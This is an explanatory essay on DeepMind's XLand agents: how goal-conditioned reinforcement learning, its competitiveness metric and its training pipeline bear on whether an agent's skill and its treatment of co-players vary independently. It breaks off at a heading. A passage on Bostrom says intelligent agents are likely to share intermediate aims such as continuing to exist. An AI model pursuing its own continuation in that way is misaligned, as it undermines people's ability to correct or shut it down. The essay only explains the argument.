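# Open-ended training of agents across cooperative and competitive games, and what it shows about capability and social disposition

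## What it means for capability and social disposition to come apart

In 2021 the AI company DeepMind trained a neural network to play a great many different games in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, coloured floors and movable objects. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, then tested it on games that it had never met in training. One of them was King of the Hill, where a player scores only while it stands alone on the top floor. The network's player climbed the hill, stayed there and pushed the other player away whenever it came near. Another was Catch Em All, where both players score once five particular objects from across the world lie close together. The same network scored there as well. (The table of results marks only whether it ever reached a rewarding state, so it gives no idea of how the two players shared the carrying.)

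The same network played both games without retraining. An observer might call the agent aggressive after seeing only the first game, or a good team player after seeing only the second. Researchers can use such a case to study whether skilled agents tend to treat others well, badly or in no particular way, but they first have to separate several things that labels like "aggressive" conflate.

### Reward, policy and goal

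DeepMind used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The learned rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action is its policy; here the policy is a neural network. Training searches for the policy that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[ γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

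Each r is the reward at one moment of play, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less, and E is the average over all random outcomes. In XLand, play lasts 900 moments, or two minutes, and the reward is 1 at each moment when the player's goal is satisfied and 0 otherwise. A player therefore does best by reaching its goal early and keeping it satisfied.

Many game-playing agents have only one goal, which is built into the reward of the one game they train on. XLand's agent has a goal-conditioned policy, meaning that its network receives a description of the current goal along with the picture of the world, and acts differently for different descriptions. The reward is not an input to the policy, so during play the agent has to infer from its observations whether its goal is currently satisfied. It also doesn't receive the goals of the other players, called co-players,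 so it has no direct information about whether each one is a partner or a rival.

A game is cooperative when its players score together, as when both score while a yellow pyramid is near a yellow sphere. It is competitive when one player's scoring prevents the other from scoring, as in hide and seek, where the seeker scores while it sees the hider and the hider scores while it stays out of sight. Some games are mixed, such as XLand's Coop or Not, in which both players can choose between a cooperative way to score and a competitive one. The combination of the players' goals determines which kind of game it is. If a player whose goal is to bring the pyramid and sphere together gets a co-player whose goal is to keep them apart, the game becomes competitive, even though the first player's goal hasn't changed.

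### Behaviour, disposition, final goal and capability

Behaviour is what an observer can see an agent do in a particular game, such as pushing a co-player off a hilltop. A social disposition is a stable tendency to help, harm or disregard others that persists when the incentives change. Pushing in King of the Hill is poor evidence of a hostile disposition because it earns reward. If the rules changed so that two players could share the summit without either losing reward, a hostile agent would keep pushing and an indifferent one would have no reason to, but under the original rules the two look identical. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), a summary of the work for a wider public, describes the agents' intentions as hard to pinpoint, since much of their behaviour looked accidental yet occurred consistently.

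A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Final goals can include how others fare, and then they will show up as a social disposition. But an agent can also help purely as a means. A player may carry objects to a shared pile because the pile earns it points, without valuing its partner's score at all. In XLand, the network receives a goal description that people can read. Training establishes only that the network's behaviour tends to fit this description, but people can easily mistake the description for the agent's final goal.

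Capability is how well an agent attains goals across many tasks. Stooke and colleagues compared two successive versions of their agent on King of the Hill. The earlier version sometimes got stuck in a loop and never reached the summit, while the later one got there more reliably. Once on top, both stayed and pushed the co-player away. The later version was more capable, but Stooke and colleagues reported no change in how it treated a co-player at the summit. A lack of capability can also be mistaken for a lack of goodwill, because an agent that gets lost on the way to help its partner will get the same score as one that finds the partner and ignores it.

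### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a standard philosophical formulation of the idea that capability and motivation can vary independently. His orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The term "orthogonal" refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

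A search for good plans can serve any goal, so greater skill at searching does not by itself determine which goal an agent has. One of Bostrom's examples is an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would find out what is worth doing and be moved to act by that knowledge. Bostrom can answer with David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, but he does not need Hume to be right, because a strong enough standing desire might override any motivating beliefs the agent acquired, or high intelligence might not bring such beliefs with it.

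Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from richer notions of rationality, on which some aims are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether this man is irrational. His thesis requires only that the man could still be a superb planner.

Bostrom allows some exceptions, which he considers weak constraints. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complicated motives. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. To have motives at all, an agent may need to integrate them with its decision-making, which also takes processing power. This last condition matters for game-playing networks because people can reasonably disagree about whether these networks have final goals in Bostrom's sense.

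Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which agents are logically possible, not which are likely. He adds in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis would remain true whether every capable agent ever built turned out friendly or ruthless. A given training method might very strongly favour some combinations of skill and motive over others, and finding out which ones requires evidence about that method.

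That evidence is hard to get from behaviour. Bostrom himself argues in the same paper for "instrumental convergence", the claim that certain intermediate aims, such as continuing to exist, are useful for almost any final goal, so intelligent agents with very different final goals are likely to share them. If cooperation is often useful in this way, agents that care about quite different things may all cooperate.

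### Why agents trained without human data are informative

Bostrom lists inheritance as one way to predict what an artificial mind will pursue, since a digital emulation of a human brain might keep the motives of the original. Training on human writing, or on recordings of people playing, is a looser form of inheritance. Human text includes many people who help each other and keep their promises, and many who do neither, so an agent that learns to imitate it may pick up social habits along with skills. If that agent later cooperates, it is hard to tell whether the cooperation came from its capability or from the people it imitated.

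DeepMind trained the XLand agent without human interaction data. The agent learned from its own play, alongside co-players that at first stood still or moved at random and later included agents from earlier rounds of training, so it cannot have picked up a tendency to cooperate from human text or demonstrations. If it helps a partner, the cause must be in the games, the rewards, the co-players or the network.

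Stooke and colleagues at DeepMind designed most of the training setup. They built the world and its physics, chose which relations between objects and players could figure in a goal, fixed the reward at 1 or 0, and gave the network a component that mirrors the logical structure of the goals. They also influenced how often helping another player earned a reward. They spread their evaluation games evenly from fully cooperative to fully competitive, and generated candidate training games in a similar way. An automatic filter then chose among the candidates, but the researchers decided how many cooperative games it could choose from, and a different supply might well have produced an agent that plays differently with others.

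### Comparing agents, and comparing one agent with itself

Suppose an agent trained on a cooperative game becomes helpful, and another trained on a competitive game becomes ruthless. This between-agent comparison leaves too many possible explanations. The agents had different rewards, but they may also differ in network design, length of training, what they can see and what their worlds allow them to do. A within-agent comparison puts one trained network into both games. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same in each, so they cannot by themselves explain a difference in behavior.

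Two well-known projects from before XLand show why researchers mostly had to settle for comparisons between agents. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained a population of 30 DeepMind agents on Capture the Flag, a mode of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to seize each other's flags. The agents received only the pixels on the screen and the game's points, with no model of human play to start from. In a tournament with mixed teams, they had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. The only humans who beat a pair of agents in the tournament had an agent as their teammate, and those teams had a win probability of only 5%. Each of the 30 agents also learned its own internal reward, a private weighting of the game's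 points, so even agents from the same project differed in more than experience.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide and seek with one to three players on each side. Hiders received 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the reverse. The agents received no reward for touching the boxes and ramps in the play area. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to get in, and 10 million rounds later the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. Hiders also divided the work. In the preparation time before the seekers could move, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

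Both games combine cooperation and rivalry, which makes the two sorts of comparison harder to separate. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiments, all agents shared one set of weights, so the same network played both hider and seeker and worked with whoever was on its side at the time. (Agents with separate weights went through the same stages of strategy but needed more experience.) A Capture the Flag agent also had to treat teammates and opponents differently within a single match. So there was evidence before XLand that one network can help some players and oppose others.

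The payoff structure never varied in either project. Each agent always had one team that shared its interests and another that opposed them. Finding out how a hider would treat seekers whose reward rose and fell with its own would have required training new agents on a new game, and any difference in social behaviour would again have been between different agents. As Stooke and colleagues point out, agents of this generation could often play only the games they had trained on, and a changed goal could make them fail catastrophically.

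XLand's goal-conditioned network can play the changed game directly, and its test games included versions of both Capture the Flag and hide and seek. But two XLand games usually differ in more than their goals. King of the Hill and Catch Em All also have different landscapes, and a co-player with a different goal will act differently, which gives the network something else to respond to. Comparing one network across games also holds its capability fixed. To find out whether an agent treats others differently as it becomes more capable, researchers have to compare checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training.

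## How XLand builds cooperative, competitive and independent games

Stooke and colleagues build each XLand task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is the physical arena as it is when play begins, and the game gives each player a goal. Each co-player follows its own policy and may be a skilled agent or a program that never moves. Researchers can change any one of these components and keep the rest, but XLand's official measure of a game's competitiveness depends only on the goals.

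### Worlds, players and gadgets

A world is a walled rectangle that a program fills with floor tiles at up to six heights and ramps between them. The program follows rules about which tiles can be next to each other, so that they form a connected landscape. Stooke and colleagues estimate that even a nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ landscapes. The worlds also contain cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. These objects obey simulated physics, so a sphere on a slope rolls down. Another routine adjusts each world to its game so that the playable area contains every object and floor colour in the players' goals.

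Each game has up to three players, who move around in first-person view, can pick up objects with a beam, and carry one gadget each. The freeze gadget works only on objects and fixes one in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or player from the world for three seconds. The target then reappears where it started, so a tagged player also loses the time it takes to walk back.

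Players can obstruct others in any game by tagging them. XLand gives no reward for tagging itself, but some goals make it a way to earn reward. In Tag Fiesta, one of the hand-written test games, each player scores while another player is touching none of the floors, and a tagged player meets that condition by vanishing from the world.

### Goals and the reward rule

The smallest unit of a goal is a predicate, a statement about the world that is either true or false at a given moment. XLand has four relations from which to make them:

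- *near*: two things are at most one metre apart (a player is 1.65 metres tall).
- *on*: a player or object is touching a floor of a given colour.
- *hold*: a player has an object in its beam.
- *see*: something is in a player's field of view, or, between two objects, nothing blocks the straight line from one to the other.

Stooke and colleagues applied these relations to nine kinds of object (they left out the slabs), five floor colours and the words "me" and "opponent", which gave 212 predicates. "Opponent" means any co-player, including a partner.

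A goal joins predicates with "and" to make an option, and joins options with "or". One of their examples reads, in words: hold a purple sphere while being near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. Any predicate can also appear in negated form, as the last one does here. Writing φᵢⱼ(s) for the truth value, 1 or 0, of predicate j in option i when the world is in state s, the reward at that moment is

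r(s) = maxᵢ [ minⱼ φᵢⱼ(s) ]

Each option's value is the minimum of its predicates, and the player's reward is the maximum across options. The player therefore receives 1 on each timestep when every predicate in at least one option is true, and 0 otherwise. An option with only two of its three predicates true adds no reward. A player that satisfies its goal for half of the 900 timesteps receives a total of 450, before discounting later rewards.

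Every predicate describes something physical, such as where a co-player stands or what it carries, and none refers to a co-player's reward. XLand therefore never rewards a player for another's success as such. Helping another player earns reward only if it brings about a state that the helper's own goal includes.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that about 200 predicates, combined into goals with three options of three predicates each, yield more than 10¹⁸ different goals and more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

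### Exploration difficulty, cooperativeness and competitiveness

To place a game between cooperation and competition, Stooke and colleagues count predicate states. A predicate state is one combination of truth values for all the predicates in the players' goals. A game with one predicate has two such states, a game with two independent predicates has four, and so on. If N is the total number, then

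exploration difficulty κ = (states in which no player scores) / N

cooperativeness = (states in which every player scores) / (states in which at least one player scores)

competitiveness = 1 − cooperativeness

Exploration difficulty, κ, roughly measures how hard it is to find any reward by chance. If each predicate were true half the time, independently of the others, at least one player would receive a reward a fraction 1 − κ of the time.

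Suppose first that an agent and its co-player have the same goal, which is for the yellow pyramid to be near the yellow sphere. The game contains one predicate and so has two states. Both players score when the objects are near each other and neither scores when they are apart, so exploration difficulty is 1/2. The only state that rewards either player rewards both, so cooperativeness is 1/1 and competitiveness is 0.

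If the co-player has the negated goal, that the pyramid *not* be near the sphere, the game still has two states. The agent scores when the objects are together, and the co-player scores when they are apart. Exploration difficulty drops to 0 because someone scores in each state. No state rewards both players, so cooperativeness is 0/2 and competitiveness is 1.

If the co-player instead wants to hold the purple cube, which is unrelated to the agent's goal, the game has two predicates and four states. Nobody scores in the first state, only the agent scores in the second, only the co-player in the third, and both in the fourth. Exploration difficulty is 1/4. Of the three states where somebody scores, both players score in one, so cooperativeness is 1/3 and competitiveness is 2/3. Stooke and colleagues list the same figures for a simple game in which one player must hold a yellow sphere and the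 other must be near a yellow pyramid.

They also define a fourth quantity, balance, because one player's goal may simply be harder than the other's:

balance(G) = max over ξ of cooperativeness(ξ(G))

Here ξ is a change to the goals that should make no difference to their difficulty, such as replacing a yellow sphere by a purple one throughout a goal. If such a change can turn one player's goal into the other's, the goals are equally hard and balance is 1. A game can be fully competitive and fully balanced, as when two players each want the same black cube on their own base floor and off the other's. Hide and seek is fully competitive with a balance of 1/3. (The text describes ξ as a recolouring of objects, but hide and seek has no objects in its goals. One gets 1/3 by exchanging "me" and "opponent" in the hider's goal, so the set of changes in use was probably wider than that.)

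### What the measure misses

The agent's goal of bringing the pyramid and sphere together does not conflict with the co-player's goal involving the purple cube, and each could play without affecting the other's score. Yet their game scores 2/3, which is closer to hide and seek than to a shared task. The formula measures how often players score at the same moment, and players with unrelated goals often succeed at different moments. It does not measure whether one player's progress sets the other back.

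If both players want to hold the yellow sphere, the game gets the same score as the purple cube game, even though anyone watching would call only the yellow sphere game a contest. The two goals are different predicates, one about each player, and XLand technically allows two players to hold an object at once, so the count is the same.

The figure for independent pursuits isn't even constant. It depends on how demanding the goals are, as the last two rows below show.

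| Agent's goal | Co-player's goal | States in which someone scores | States in which both score | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid near sphere | The same | 1 of 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pyramid near sphere | The negation | 2 of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pyramid near sphere | Hold the purple cube | 3 of 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Hold the yellow sphere | Hold the yellow sphere | 3 of 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Three conditions, all required | Three unrelated conditions, all required | 15 of 64 | 1 | 14/15 |
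| Three conditions, any one enough | Three unrelated conditions, any one enough | 63 of 64 | 49 | 2/9 |

The formula rates games with strict goals as almost fully competitive, because the players rarely score together by chance, and games with lenient goals as almost fully cooperative, because the players nearly always score together. Stooke and colleagues report that their training games gradually became more competitive, and stricter goals could explain some of that change.

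With three players, a game can count as fully competitive even when two of them have the same goal. If two players want the pyramid near the sphere and the third wants it elsewhere, every state rewards some players and not others, so competitiveness is 1.

The count also leaves out the world and the co-players' behaviour. Stooke and colleagues describe a game in which each of two players scores for holding a purple sphere or a yellow one. If the co-player takes the purple sphere and leaves, the best reply may be to fetch the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the best reply may be to hide, or to tag it first. Of the game's 16 predicate states, 15 reward at least one player and nine of those reward both, so competitiveness is 2/5 in both cases. Even in a game with competitiveness 1, a co-player that never moves offers no resistance.

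Finally, every predicate state carries equal weight, however rarely it occurs in play. In one test, the agent had to put a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow cube while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. This goal is met in one of the eight predicate states, but in only a tiny share of the ways three cubes can be arranged in a large room.

Some of this trouble comes from trying to place all games on a single scale, and game theorists who start from payoffs run into it too. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes a method, due to Kalai and Kalai, that splits any two-player game into a part in which both players receive the same amount and a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players' payoffs are x and y, the common part is (x + y)/2 for each, and the competitive part is (x − y)/2 for the first player and the negative of that for the second. When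 only the agent has reached its goal, the payoffs are 1 and 0, so the common part is 1/2 each and the competitive part is +1/2 and −1/2. The split therefore includes a competitive part even though neither player can affect the other's score.

*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) helps to explain why. It shows that some games are strategically equivalent both to a game of pure common interest and to a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The simplest example is a game in which each player's payoff depends only on its own choices. If the agent's payoff is u and the co-player's is v, changing the agent's payoff to u + v or u − v would not change its best choice, because it has no influence on v. The same is true of the co-player if its payoff changes to u + v or v − u. The game is therefore equivalent both to one of pure common interest, where both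 players receive u + v, and to a zero-sum game, where the agent receives u − v and the co-player receives v − u. Such a game has no natural place on a scale from cooperative to competitive. In XLand, payoffs are independent in this way only as long as the players don't interfere with each other, since a player with a tagging gadget can always affect the other's payoff.

### What the agent can see of all this

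At each timestep the policy receives a colour picture of 72 by 96 pixels, a few readings about its own movement and about anything it is holding, its own last action, and its goal. DeepMind describes the goal to the public as a text description. In the technical account it is a pair of small tables, one that lists the predicates and another that marks which option each belongs to and whether it is negated. The co-player's goal is not among the inputs, and neither is the reward. (During training, a separate part of the network that estimates future reward does get the last reward, but it plays no part in choosing actions.)

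In the pyramid-and-sphere example, the agent receives the same goal input in all three games, whether its co-player wants the objects together, wants them apart, or is after the purple cube. Over many training games, the agent might learn how often a goal of this form comes with a rival, but it would then expect a rival equally in all three games. Even if the agent could see its reward, this would be of little direct help, because the reward depends only on where the pyramid and sphere are, regardless of who put them there.

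The only remaining clue to the co-player's goal is its behaviour. A partner may carry the pyramid towards the sphere, a rival may carry it away, and a player after the purple cube will probably touch neither. The network's memory lasts through the game, so it can in principle use what it saw the co-player do a minute earlier to share the carrying with a partner or guard the objects against a rival. But a clumsy partner may knock the pyramid away and look like a rival, and a motionless co-player gives no clue to which of the three goals it has.

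The agent also does not look for this evidence, as far as one test shows. Stooke and colleagues set up a game in which the co-player followed the agent, and the agent scored if the co-player stood on a particular floor. The agent only had to walk there and let the co-player follow, but it never scored. The researchers explain that it would have had to experiment to discover how the co-player reacts, which it does not do. So if the agent distinguishes partners from rivals, it probably does so by reacting to what they happen to do.

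Some goals mention the co-player, which gives the agent more information. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is *see(me, opponent)* and the hider's is *not(see(opponent, me))*. The hider knows from its goal that the co-player's line of sight matters, but not whether the co-player is looking for it. Stooke and colleagues point out that in training the agent also played games where its goal was to see the other player, who had a completely different goal.

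In King of the Hill, the agent's goal is to be alone at the top. This gives it reason to push a co-player off the summit even if that player wandered up by accident and has no goal there. The opposition is part of the agent's own goal, whereas with the pyramid and sphere it depends entirely on what the other player wants.

Players can also be rivals when their goals are worded identically. DeepMind gives the example of a symmetric hide and seek in which each player has the goal "see the opponent and make the opponent not see me". There are four possible states, depending on whether each player sees the other. Each player scores in exactly one state, and the two never score in the same one, so competitiveness is 1. The shared pyramid goal has a competitiveness of 0 because it contains neither "me" nor "opponent" and so describes the same state for both players.

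Later environments based on XLand, from DeepMind and other researchers, hide different information from players. In XLand-MiniGrid, a flat grid version from 2024, an agent does not receive even its own goal and can only infer the task by looking around and trying things out, as *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduces XLand 2.0, which adds rules for what happens when players bring objects together. Its designers can hide some or all of these rules from the players.

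### How the games were generated

Stooke and colleagues found that drawing goals at random misses some kinds of games. In their simple version of this method, a program picks six predicates and fills in a table with one row for each option. It writes 1 where a predicate must be true, −1 where it must be false and 0 where it doesn't matter, with at most three non-zero entries in a row. None of the games sampled this way had an extreme value of competitiveness, so none was both fully competitive and fully balanced. Competitiveness and balance were also strongly correlated.

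The logic of goals explains why randomly chosen goals are seldom fully competitive or fully cooperative. Two goals rule each other out only if every option of one contradicts every option of the other, meaning that in each pair, one option requires a predicate that the other forbids. If each goal has three options, there are nine pairs, and randomly chosen goals will seldom contradict each other in all nine. Full cooperation is no more likely, because it requires both goals to be true in exactly the same states.

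Stooke and colleagues therefore used a local search. They chose target values for competitiveness and balance and started from a random game, in which three of the six predicates were recoloured copies of the other three. The program then tried small edits to one player's goal:

- reverse the sign of an entry in the table;
- add or remove a predicate;
- copy an option from the other player's goal, as it stands or negated.

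Copying an option makes the goals more alike, and copying it in negated form makes them conflict. The program discarded edits that produced repeated options or a trivial game, one in which every policy does equally well. It kept the edit that brought the game closest to the targets and continued until the game reached them, the steps ran out or every edit moved the game further away. It ran this search ten times for each game and kept the best result. Some targets are impossible. For example, no game with a single option and a single predicate has competitiveness 0.25 and balance 0.75. Because the search is slow, the program also made variants quickly by recolouring the objects in finished games, which leaves competitiveness and balance unchanged.

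The program built each three-player game from a finished two-player game, without a separate search. It mixed options from the two existing goals to make a third, negated predicates at random and shuffled the goals among the players.

Stooke and colleagues divided the range of competitiveness and balance into cells, with separate cells for some of the extreme values, and took the same number of games from each cell for both the evaluation games and the candidate training games. Random goals would have produced almost no fully cooperative or fully competitive games, so the agent's supply of them was a design choice. But the cells are based on the competitiveness formula, so an equal number of games in each does not mean an equal number of occasions to help and to fight. In many of the games between the extremes, the players may have been able to ignore each other safely.

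## How one agent was trained on all of these games

Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of XLand tasks wasn't enough to produce an agent that could play them, so they added slower processes around it. Every few seconds, reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights. Over hours, the training system changes which games each network practises and replaces weaker networks with copies of better ones. Over days, a trained network becomes the teacher of a new generation.

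### Learning from the agent's own reward

Each new network starts by acting almost at random, and reinforcement learning then favours actions that earn more reward than the network predicted. The agent is rewarded only for meeting its own goal, never for a co-player's success as such. The co-player's reward isn't used to adjust the weights, choose the games or compare agents. When two players both want the pyramid near the sphere, they are rewarded together, but the algorithm treats this game the same as one in which only the agent has that goal.

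The algorithm treats co-players as part of the environment, much like the physics. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation for non-specialists on the forum LessWrong, adds that no component directly predicts what another player will do. An agent trained this way can still appear to anticipate others, because it has been in many similar situations and learned which actions earned reward in them.

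The co-players also do not learn. After the first generation, agents train with the best agent from every earlier generation, as well as the original motionless and random players. Stooke and colleagues report that the final agent trained only with co-players from previous generations, although the LessWrong explanation describes agents in the same population as playing each other. The final agent therefore never practised with a copy of its current self, or with a co-player that learned from how the agent treated it. The earlier agents are also goal-conditioned, so the same network could be a partner in one game and a rival in the next.

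Training discounted future reward by a factor of γ = 0.99 per timestep. XLand runs at 7.5 timesteps a second, so a reward one minute away had about 1% of the weight of an immediate one (0.99⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.011). The agent therefore had almost no incentive to do a co-player a favour that would be repaid only late in the game.

### Filtering the games

Most randomly chosen tasks teach an agent nothing, because it either never scores or scores whatever it does. The training system therefore tries out each candidate task, with ten rounds played by the agent and ten by a control policy that acts at random. It accepts the task for training only if

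- the agent seldom gets a high score on it already,
- the agent usually beats the random policy by some margin, and
- the random policy has a low average score.

Under one example set of thresholds from Stooke and colleagues, a task is dropped if random play earns 5 or more of the possible 900 points, or if the agent earns more than 450 in any of its ten rounds.

These rules also affected which cooperative games the agent trained on, though Stooke and colleagues do not discuss this. Suppose again that both players want the pyramid near the sphere. If a strong co-player brings the objects together by itself, the random policy scores too, and the system rejects the task. If the task needs two competent players and the co-player never moves, the agent cannot score, and the system rejects that task as well. The agent therefore got little practice in games where it could leave all the work to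 its partner. In the cooperative games that remained, its own contribution made a difference, and in many of them it could probably do the whole job alone.

### Populations and generations

Stooke and colleagues trained a population of agents at the same time, each with its own filter thresholds and learning rate. They compared the agents by their normalised score on each goal, which is the agent's reward with the least favourable mix of co-players, divided by the highest such reward that any mixture of agents from a reference pool can get. Doing well with a helpful partner therefore doesn't raise an agent's score if the agent does badly with an unhelpful one.

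The system compares agents by the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores. An agent with a 10th-percentile score of 80%, for example, scores at least 80% on nine-tenths of the goals. Every 100 million steps, the system checks for a pair in which one agent is at least as good as the other at all three percentiles and more than 1% better on the sum of the three. It then replaces the weaker agent's weights, thresholds and current training tasks with the better agent's, making small random changes to some of the thresholds. This rule puts agents that excel at a few games but fail at many at a disadvantage.

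The simpler aim of the first two generations was to score at all in as many tasks as possible. In self reward-play, the agent earned reward alternately for satisfying its goal and for undoing it, repeatedly within the same round. This encouraged it to keep changing the world, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent that has reached its goal risks losing reward if it touches anything.

By the end of generation 2, the best agent got some reward in 91% of test tasks, but its 10th-percentile score was only 23%. Agents in generations 3 to 5 trained on the ordinary reward again, and selection switched to percentile scores.

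Each generation after the first began by imitating the best agent of the one before. For the first 4 billion steps, the system penalised the student for choosing actions with different probabilities from its teacher's. It applied this penalty only when the previous timestep had brought no reward, so the student copied how its teacher reached a goal but not what the teacher did afterwards. In King of the Hill, the student would directly imitate the climb but not the pushing of a co-player off the summit, though habits learned in one situation can carry over to another.

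After that, the new agent learned from reward alone. Stooke and colleagues tested whether the fresh start was worthwhile by continuing to train generation 4, and generation 5 still overtook it after equal training time. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes DeepMind's later Adaptive Agent, which kept parts of this training method. It also learned by imitating a trained agent and from a sequence of tasks selected from a large pool sampled in advance.

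### How the network combines the scene and the goal

All of this would be of limited use if the network had to learn every goal from scratch. Stooke and colleagues designed it so that what it learns about the world can serve many goals. At each timestep it works as follows:

1. A recurrent core, the part of the network with memory, takes in the current picture and updates a summary of the scene. It does not receive the goal.
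2. Another part converts the goal into a list of 256 numbers.
3. A predictor estimates from the summary whether each predicate in the goal is true at the moment. During training, the system corrects these estimates against the actual state of the world.
4. The goal-attention module uses the goal and the estimates to select which parts of the summary to emphasise. The result is a version of the summary fitted to the goal.
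5. The module repeats this for each option in the goal, as if that option were the whole goal, and predicts how much reward the agent would get by pursuing it.
6. It blends the versions, with most weight on the one that has the highest predicted reward, and the final layers choose an action from the blend.

Steps 5 and 6 rest on a simple piece of logic. A player who can score through A or B can always do at least as well as one who can score only through A, since it is free to ignore B. If V*(g) is the most reward that any policy could get with goal g, and g₁, g₂ and so on are its options, then

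V*(g) ≥ maxᵢ V*(gᵢ)

In one recorded game, the agent could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It first headed for the floor. After about two and a half seconds it saw the sphere, the predicted reward for that option rose sharply, and the agent took the pyramid to the sphere instead.

The recurrent core doesn't receive the goal, and this is the most important feature for the question of capability and disposition. Stooke and colleagues explain that it forces the network to divide its reasoning into a goal-invariant part, the core, and a goal-conditioned part that comes after it. In hide and seek, for example, the same summary of the co-player's position can help the agent keep the co-player in sight as seeker or get away as hider. The design therefore builds in some separation of skill from goal. If the network turns out to be equally skilful as a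 partner and as a rival, this shows that such an agent is possible, but it is weaker evidence that varied training would separate skill from goal in a network without this design.

When Stooke and colleagues removed the goal-attention module, the network still learned, but its 10th-percentile score fell by roughly 30%. They do not report how this simpler network treated its co-players, which would be the more useful comparison here.

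The researchers also tested whether the agent could handle a change of goal during play, which never happened in training. In 500 simple tasks with motionless co-players, the agent pursued one goal for a minute and then received another. It did almost exactly as well as an agent whose memory was wiped when the goal changed. The researchers suggest that the division within the network may explain this. The earlier experience evidently did not interfere with the new goal, but a minute of exploring the same world did not noticeably help either, so it is unclear how much reusable knowledge the agent's memory contained.

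The core is also less separate from the goal than the layout suggests. It never receives the goal, but its inputs include the results of pursuing it. After the agent has carried a pyramid towards a sphere for a minute, its memory will contain a good deal of evidence about the goal. Reward also shaped the core's weights. If few goals had involved watching other players, training would have done less to make the core keep track of them.

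It isn't known how much the summary records about co-players. Stooke and colleagues searched the network's internal activity for ten properties, such as whether the agent was holding something and whether its goal was currently satisfied. None concerned what a co-player was doing or trying to do. They found that the agent mainly tracked the predicates in the option it was pursuing, not those in its other options.

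The design also limits how far we can say the agent understands its goals. In the comments on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, the post's author disputes that the agent receives goals in language, because "or" is built into the module, which has a separate copy of itself for each option. A goal that doesn't fit this format has to be rewritten first. For example, "(A or B) and (C or D)" becomes a list of four options.

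### Scale and results

Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, according to DeepMind, which combined into 3.4 million tasks and 200 billion steps of experience. At normal speed, that many steps would take roughly 850 years. (DeepMind's own chart of the final generation stops at 152 billion steps, and the company does not explain the difference.)

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks, made by combining each of 1,678 pairs of games and worlds with each of seven co-players. The games and worlds were new to the agent. It got some reward in 95% of the tasks. Its 10th-percentile normalised score was 82% and its median was 112%. A score can exceed 100% because the reference pool for these tests consisted of older agents, which the new one often outplayed.

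The 95% figure is lenient, because a task counts if the agent is rewarded in just one of 900 timesteps. Stooke and colleagues judged the remaining tasks impossible for humans too. In one, a physics bug put the object out of reach. All the others required the agent to make its co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which it could not force the co-player to do.

Some of the hand-written tests suggest that this was also a gap in the agent's skills. It never scored in six of the 42, and three of those six required it to get another player to a certain place. Two of the three used the co-player that follows the agent, so success was possible. After 30 minutes of extra training on the easier of these two, the agent learned to lead its follower to the right floor. The task filter may help explain why it had not learned this before, because a task on which the agent never scores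 cannot pass the filter's second test.

### The drift towards competitive games

The candidate games were spread evenly from cooperative to competitive, but the games that passed the filter were not. Stooke and colleagues found that from generation 3 onwards, the training games became more competitive and the co-players in them became stronger. Goals had fewer options, and more predicates had to change before the agent could score. Nobody set these changes directly; the filter selected games based only on how well the agent and the random policy were scoring.

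The stricter goals raise XLand's measure of competitiveness by themselves, but the filter's rules may also raise it. As co-players improve, more cooperative games become easy, because a strong partner can satisfy the shared goal whatever the agent does. In a competitive game, a stronger co-player keeps the agent's score down, so the agent still has something to learn. The filter would then discard cooperative games faster than competitive ones. Stooke and colleagues did not test this explanation.

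Whatever the cause, later generations had more practice against capable rivals than the even supply of candidate games would suggest. The final agent also had higher normalised scores on more competitive games. These scores compare it with older agents, so they mean that training brought the largest gains in those games, not that competing was easier for the agent than cooperating.

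## How the XLand agent behaved towards other players

Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 test games by hand because it is often hard to tell what a computer-generated goal requires of a player. They used none of these games in training. Some have features that their generator would rarely or never produce, such as a world without ramps. The same network played every game, so its behaviour can be compared across very different payoffs.

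### The hand-written games

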